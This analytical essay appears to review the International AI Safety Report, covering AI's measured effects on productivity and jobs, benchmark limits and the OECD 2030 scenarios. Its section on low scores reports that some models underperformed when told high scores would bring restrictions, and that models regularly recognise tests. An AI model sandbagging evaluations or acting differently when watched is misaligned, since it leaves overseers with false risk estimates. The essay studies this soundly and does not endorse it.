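| AI helps, but spreads slowly | Gains appear first where people use AI most, then grow as other firms adopt it |
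| AI already has effects that the statistics miss | Larger or more detailed datasets reveal changes that national averages hide |

AI's measured gains are smaller in ordinary work than in trials, which supports the idea that it helps only a little, though not in every job. Danish users reported saving 2.8% of their time, whereas trials in some of the same occupations often found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is partly because the trials concentrated on occupations with the largest gains and partly because many workplaces lack the favourable conditions of an experiment. Self-reported savings can also be wrong, as they were for METR's programmers. But the trials measured real improvements in writing, customer support and other work.

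The International AI Safety Report gives the most attention to slow adoption. In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues write that programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release, but healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to adopt AI quickly.

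Bengio and colleagues also describe a dispute about how long such delays will last. They cite surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming showing that Americans are adopting generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet, which suggests that deployment could speed up once companies see clear gains. For the opposing view, they cite *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt however fast the technology improves. Bengio and colleagues don't take a side, but they warn that rules written for rapid deployment may come too early and that rules which assume slow deployment may be too weak.

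The two sides partly mean different things by adoption. Millions of people can try a chatbot within weeks, but a hospital that wants to reorganise its work around one has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Fast uptake by individuals is therefore weak evidence that organisations will reorganise quickly.

The survey that Bengio and colleagues cited by mistake is good evidence of such delays. Humlum and Vestergaard found that only about 23% of workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took planned to use it for such a task in the next two weeks. The others mainly cited a need for training (42%) and restrictions by employers (36%). Telling a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them changed their beliefs, but not how much they used it.

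Some of these barriers fell quickly. A year later, about 43% of workers in the same occupations said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only about 6% said their employer banned it. Encouragement was associated with a rise from 47% to 83% in a typical worker's chance of having used a chatbot.

But slow adoption can't explain everything, because the Danish workplaces where adoption was furthest along showed no effect on jobs either. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. Employment and wage bills at these workplaces still followed the same path as elsewhere. Defenders of the slow-adoption view can reply that giving people a chatbot is only the first step, and that the larger gains will come when firms redesign the work.

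The third explanation, that the statistics are too coarse, is partly about sample size. The main US household survey covered about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month in recent years. The payroll data cover 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 alone, so they can clearly show a gap that sampling noise would hide in the survey. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that seasonal trends, natural disasters and economic disruptions also move the unemployment rate, which makes it hard to isolate AI's contribution.

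Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem in their discussion of evidence gaps. Data on AI use by occupation are scarce, so most studies rely on exposure as a stand-in. The Danish records are an exception, and they are precise enough to rule out large effects on pay, but they don't show how much an accountant or teacher gets done in an hour, which is where a gain would appear first.

Slow adoption and coarse statistics together seem to explain most of the missing effect. The 1.2% calculation relies only on modest use and noisy data. But if a large share of workers come to use AI for much of the day and national productivity still doesn't change, the view that AI helps only a little will be much more convincing.

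### What managers report and what researchers have measured

AI's effects should appear in companies before they appear in whole countries, but much of the evidence about companies comes from surveys of managers. McKinsey (August 2026) reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of surveyed companies saw some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. AI models improved greatly over the same period, so better models don't lead to profit by themselves.

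The 37% is still a poor measure of what AI does for a company. It measures how many companies see an effect, not how large the effect is. Managers may also be unable to separate AI's contribution from other influences on profit. Even correct answers could miss a gain in productivity. If every firm in an industry cuts costs with AI and competition forces prices down, customers receive most of the benefit and profits hardly change.

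Other surveys of firms have similar limits. Humlum and Vestergaard cite work by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that many firms had adopted generative AI but perceived little effect on employment or productivity. The employment finding agrees with the Danish records, which makes it more credible. The productivity finding can't be checked in the same way, because the Danish researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. The productivity figures in Section 2.3.1 of the International AI Safety Report can't check it either, because they come from studies of tasks rather than whole firms.

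To measure AI's effect on firms, researchers would need to link records of each company's AI use to its later output and costs. Gimbel and colleagues want AI companies to publish more of the usage data this requires. In data Anthropic has already released, about half of the use of its Claude chatbot helped people with their work instead of automating it, but 77% of the tasks that business customers ran by connecting their own software to Claude were automation. A survey that asks employees how often they use AI could entirely miss the use that runs through company software, which may have the larger effect on jobs.

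## How the report combines the evidence, and what it treats as decisive

Danish pay records, olympiad problems and a trial with 16 programmers have no common scale, so anyone who combines them has to decide which should count for more. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the evidence is uneven, with robust data on some risks and only modelling, laboratory studies or theory on others, but they don't give a rule for weighing it or explain how much less a laboratory study should count.

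In the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio and colleagues quote a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and explain that "almost certainly" means 95–100% confidence. They don't give numbers for their own phrases "likely" and "most experts agree", so one reader might take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

The International AI Safety Report's closest thing to a rule for combining evidence is in section 2.1.3 of the 2026 edition, on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, a table shows whether attacks have increased, what AI is known to contribute, and how much of the increase it probably explains. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because it clearly has the necessary abilities and several sources report that attackers are using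 it. The evidence about the theft of data and passwords is weaker, so they call AI's contribution there limited and probably secondary.

The wording elsewhere suggests a similar approach, which can be reconstructed as four rules:

- A good test result is enough to show that AI can do something.
- Showing that AI is useful in ordinary work takes evidence from that work.
- A trend doesn't show that AI has changed society if something else could explain it.
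- A severe harm deserves concern if nobody has been able to rule it out.

### Five claims and what supports them

| Claim | Evidence cited | Kind of evidence | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are rising | Exam scores, olympiad results, time horizons | Tests of AI working alone | Firm: they "have continued to improve" |
| Agents can't be depended on for long tasks | METR's software tasks, a simulated office | Tests of AI working alone | Firm: reliable automation "remains infeasible" |
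| Scores overstate usefulness | Contamination studies, a review of AI-written code, the warm-model experiment | Laboratory comparisons and argument | Hedged: performance in tests "often seems to overstate" it |
| The effect on productivity is unclear | Trials with programmers, writers, consultants and support agents | Studies of people at work or on set tasks | "Inconclusive" in section 1.2, but usually a gain in section 2.3.1 |
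| AI has had no overall effect on jobs | One Danish and one US study | Employment records and surveys | Hedged in section 2.3.1, firm in the executive summary |

Test scores are enough to show that capabilities are rising, despite their flaws. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, the difference between an old model and a new one stays the same. But if newer models have seen more of the questions than older ones, contamination inflates the difference too. Olympiad results are therefore better evidence than scores on exams that anyone can download, because the olympiad's problems are new each year.

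METR's tests nearly settle the claim about agents, at least for the software tasks and systems of 2025. In a technical supplement to section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues add that models with a 50% success rate on tasks of two and a half hours succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. Those success rates show that nobody should leave an agent unchecked on a long task. But "infeasible" is too strong, because a company that can check results cheaply could still automate some of the work by running the agent several times and keeping what passes.

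No single study settles whether benchmark scores overstate usefulness. The code review was small. The warm-model experiment showed that models with equal scores can have different error rates, but it did not measure how useful either model was. The tests based on paid work would have better supported the claim that scores overstate usefulness, but section 1.2 leaves out their results. The report's hedged wording therefore fits its evidence.

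On productivity, the large studies settle that AI can help people work faster. METR's trial only qualifies that finding.

The International AI Safety Report's claim about jobs becomes stronger each time it appears. In the main text of section 2.3.1, the two studies find "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment. In that section's list of updates, the same studies found that AI "had no effect". The executive summary, which ministers are most likely to read, says that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment". A study that can't detect a small effect supports only the wording in the main text.

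### Tidy tests and untidy work

The International AI Safety Report explains the gap between rising benchmark scores and disappointing usefulness by arguing that tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Benchmark questions are complete and have known answers, whereas a real task may involve missing information, a limited budget and colleagues who disagree about what they want.

A simple calculation shows that both findings can be true. Suppose a share *m* of someone's tasks are untidy, and an AI system succeeds on a share *p* of tidy tasks and *q* of untidy ones. The share of that person's tasks it can do is

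(1 − *m*)*p* + *mq*

If 60% of a user's tasks are untidy, and a new model raises the success rate on tidy tasks from 40% to 90% but on untidy tasks only from 10% to 20%, the user's overall success rate rises from 22% to 48%. That is a gain of 26 points, compared with 50 on a benchmark made of tidy tasks.

This helps explain why productivity gains are usually smaller in real workplaces than in controlled studies, and why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It also suggests that benchmark scores should be a better guide where the real work is well defined. Cybersecurity partly fits this pattern. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that test performance in this field "is translating into real-world impacts", and a computer can check the results of tasks such as finding a flaw in a program.

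The tidiness of a task doesn't explain everything. GPT-5 did far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, although the instructions for both were equally tidy. METR's programmers probably lost time partly because they already knew their projects so well, which is a fact about the programmers rather than the tasks.

The explanation would also be circular if "untidy" just meant "whatever AI does badly", because then it could never be wrong. To avoid this, researchers have to rate how untidy tasks are before they see how AI does on them, and METR's messiness ratings were a start.

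### Whether "evaluation gap" explains anything

The 2026 edition uses the term "evaluation gap" slightly differently in each part. In the introduction to chapter 1, Bengio and colleagues use it for tests that overstate usefulness because they leave out complexity. In section 1.2, they attribute the gap to outdated tests, contamination and narrow coverage. In section 3.1, they extend the term to cover how models tend to behave as well as what they can do. In the conclusion, it means only that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict usefulness or risk.

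These versions all describe a discrepancy between how a model performs in tests and how it performs in use. "Evaluation gap" is only a name for that discrepancy, so it doesn't explain why a model disappoints users. The causes are the separate problems that Bengio and colleagues list.

Some of the problems the term covers may not be faults in the tests. A hospital may get little from an accurate diagnostic system because its staff haven't had time to change their procedures, and better tests wouldn't fix that. Bengio and colleagues discuss slow adoption separately in section 1.3, but a reader who sees only that scores don't predict "real-world utility" could easily blame the benchmark for the hospital's slow adoption.

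### Are laboratory results treated differently when they are alarming?

Bengio and colleagues discount test scores as evidence that AI is useful, but they take laboratory results seriously as evidence that it could help people make biological weapons or attack computers. In section 2.1.4, for instance, they report that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A sceptic could reply that this is also a well-defined test, while making a weapon is a less predictable project that needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

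In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that laboratory evaluations of biological risk may miss "the full complexity of actual weapons development environments". In the 2026 edition, they add that such evaluations could either overestimate or underestimate the risk. They therefore discount the results, but they don't conclude that people can stop worrying.

The main defence of this is precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *L* that has probability *p*. The safeguard is worth having if

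*p* > *c*/*L*

When the possible harm is enormous, a small probability is enough to justify precautions. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if AI gives real help as if it doesn't. A manager who was 30% sure that AI would help the office should now be about 56% sure, which may be too little to justify reorganising a department. An official who put the chance of serious help with a weapon at 1% should now put it at about 3%, which may be enough to justify a safeguard. Both have treated the evidence in the same way, but the consequences of being wrong are different.

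This is a good defence of governments and companies that act on weak evidence, but it helps Bengio and colleagues less because they make no policy recommendations. Their job is to estimate *p* and leave the decision to others, and the size of the possible harm shouldn't affect that estimate. The charge of inconsistency would be fair if they described alarming evidence in firmer terms than equally strong evidence that was less alarming.

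Bengio and colleagues at least once present a result from a contrived test in a way that reads like a measurement of real conditions, which is the mistake they warn against when they discuss usefulness. In the executive summary, they write that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Section 2.1.3 explains that the competition's organisers had added those vulnerabilities to the software. The agent also found some unintended flaws, but nobody knows what share of all such flaws it found.

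Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues are more even-handed. Experiments have found that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but in section 2.1.2 they report little evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in practice. They point out that getting people to see a message often costs more than writing it. They give a similar warning about hacking contests in section 2.1.3, where they report that one AI system finished in the top 3% of a contest for school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one.

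The International AI Safety Report also has better evidence than test scores for some risks. In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer systems. For biological risks, Anthropic compared people using AI with people who had only the internet, and found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies of this kind had found little or no effect, but they used small samples and older models. These studies are closer to the trials of programmers than to a multiple-choice exam. Researchers can't go much further, since a fully realistic experiment could break national security laws or international treaties.

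The statement that developers "could not exclude" dangerous help from their models shows that they were uncertain and chose to be careful. It is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were, because a company with poor tests may be unable to exclude such help even if its model couldn't provide it.

### Can a low score be reassuring?

A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge raises concern, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a low one may not be reassuring. In experiments, some models scored lower after being told a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do. When outside groups gave some models extra software, they reportedly found greater hacking ability than tests before release had shown. In section 3.2, Bengio and colleagues conclude more generally that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

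Taken too far, this reasoning would make the concern impossible to refute. If a high score is evidence of danger, a low score must be at least slight evidence against it. The possibility of underperformance weakens that evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model that does its best gets a high score 90% of the time, and a harmless one does so 5% of the time. If models always do their best, a low score reduces the chance of danger to

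(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%

But if a dangerous model underperforms half the time, it gets a high score only 45% of the time. A low score then reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 13%, rather than to 2.6%.

The wording in section 3.2 is compatible with this, since 13% isn't low for a severe harm. Nobody knows how often models underperform outside experiments designed to make them do so. Until researchers can estimate that, a government can't tell whether a low score means 3% or 13%.

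Bengio and colleagues don't assume that a model that looks useful will be useful, and they are similarly cautious about safeguards. In the November 2025 update, they wrote that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies between applications. So they don't assume that a safeguard that worked in a test will also work in use.

### How the wording changed between editions

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, was completed on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced test results for o3 later that month. In a note at the front, Bengio described a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or speed up, but added that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world.

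By October, Bengio and colleagues had measurements that were lacking in January. They reported that success rates on realistic workplace tasks "remain low". The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation, and the best model completed only 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning trips and making purchases.

The October update also acknowledges weaknesses in the scores. Its first chart shows AI's progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in over 100 subjects. The best score had risen from under 5% to about 26%. In describing the known shortcomings of such tests, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

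In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report gave a name to the gap between benchmark gains and real-world reliability and called it a "central challenge", but section 1.2 includes none of the October figures for workplace tasks.

Some of the claims also changed in ways that the evidence doesn't explain:

| Subject | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and travel | In limited use for planning trips, with variable results | "Cannot yet" plan and book travel |
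| AI and programmers' speed | Results differ, probably because people, projects and tools differ | "Inconclusive" |
| Overall employment | Effects "remain limited" | "No effect" in the executive summary |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | One study finds a possible decline | Several studies find a decline |
| Models recognising tests | Some "may be able to" | They "regularly" do so |

The last two changes reflect new research. The first is odd, because the claim became more negative while agents were improving. The web test from October would have supported it better than the sources Bengio and colleagues cite in February, although a 12% success rate is not the same as "cannot". The October version was more helpful on programmers, because it described what the answer might depend on.

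### Reliability in the OECD's four scenarios

For the 2026 edition, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked with the report's writers on four scenarios for AI in 2030. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities for them.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours | False statements and fragile performance, so people must give detailed instructions and review the work |
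| Progress slows | Act as a useful assistant and correct its own errors on some longer tasks | A limited ability to learn new skills or deal with other people |
| Progress continues | Do many computer-based professional tasks that take people a month | It usually needs people to set the overall direction |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise its own plans | Most physical work |

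Even in the most pessimistic scenario, AI can do tasks that take people hours. The scenario is pessimistic because somebody still has to supply the context and check the result. In the more optimistic scenarios, AI notices its own errors, remembers what it has done and needs less supervision. The scenarios therefore differ in reliability at least as much as in the difficulty of the problems AI can solve.

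Progress has not stalled so far. On METR's software tests, agents now succeed half the time on tasks of 27 hours. A working month is about 160 hours, which is roughly two and a half doublings away. If the task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents will reach month-long tasks at 50% success around the end of August 2027. At 80% success, starting from five to ten hours, they would get there between early and mid-2028. Both dates are well before 2030, but they would apply only to software work with checkable results, whereas the scenario of continued progress covers many professions.

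A weakness of the scenarios is that they put AI's abilities on a single path from worse to better, although one of the main findings of the 2026 edition is that these abilities are uneven. By 2030 AI might do a month of programming without help, as in the third scenario, and still need constant checking when it gives legal advice, as in the first. A government that plans for one scenario at a time could miss that combination.

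### Too late, too cautious or too alarmed?

When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the Key Updates, they wrote in the title that AI was advancing far faster than their own annual report could track, which is the most damaging criticism of the report. Shorter updates were a sensible response, and the two from 2025 contain evidence that the full edition lacks. But none seems to have followed the February 2026 edition, in a year when AI changed more than in the year before. Several of that edition's statements about what AI "cannot" do have been wrong for months.

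A related criticism is that the International AI Safety Report is too cautious. It assumed that time horizons would double every seven months, so its projection was even slower than Cotra's January forecast, which Cotra soon judged much too cautious. But Bengio and colleagues presented the projection as what would happen if the trend continued, and they included a scenario in which progress accelerates. They also had good reason not to base a forecast for governments on a few months of unusually fast growth.

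The evidence may be less alarming than it looks. If Naam is right about the gap between METR-style horizons and AI companies' internal ones, a government that relies on METR's trend will expect agents to transform offices sooner than they will. Bengio and colleagues can reply that they limit the trend to well-specified software tasks and list several ways in which real work is harder. But they don't estimate how large the difference is, and Naam's comparison suggests how large it might be.

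In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect organisations to adapt slowly to AI. Both worked on the 2026 edition of the report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group. Bengio and colleagues leave open the dispute between this view and the expectation of rapid adoption, which is fair to both sides but gives a minister little help in choosing between them. Some of the best evidence on the question comes from Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and it fits slow adaptation better than rapid disruption.

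The United States nominated Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce to the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition, but it isn't among the 29 countries on the 2026 panel. This narrows the report's political base, but it is no reason to doubt the evidence, since American researchers and companies still took part. It may make the conclusions easier to ignore in the United States, where most of the leading models come from.

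The UN's scientific panel and its July 2026 preliminary report have a wider remit than the International AI Safety Report, which also affects the kind of evidence available. Bengio and colleagues chose the risks that scientists understand least, so they often have to rely on laboratory tests and forecasts. On some of the UN panel's additional subjects, such as child safety, researchers can more often study people whom AI has already affected and infer less from model tests.
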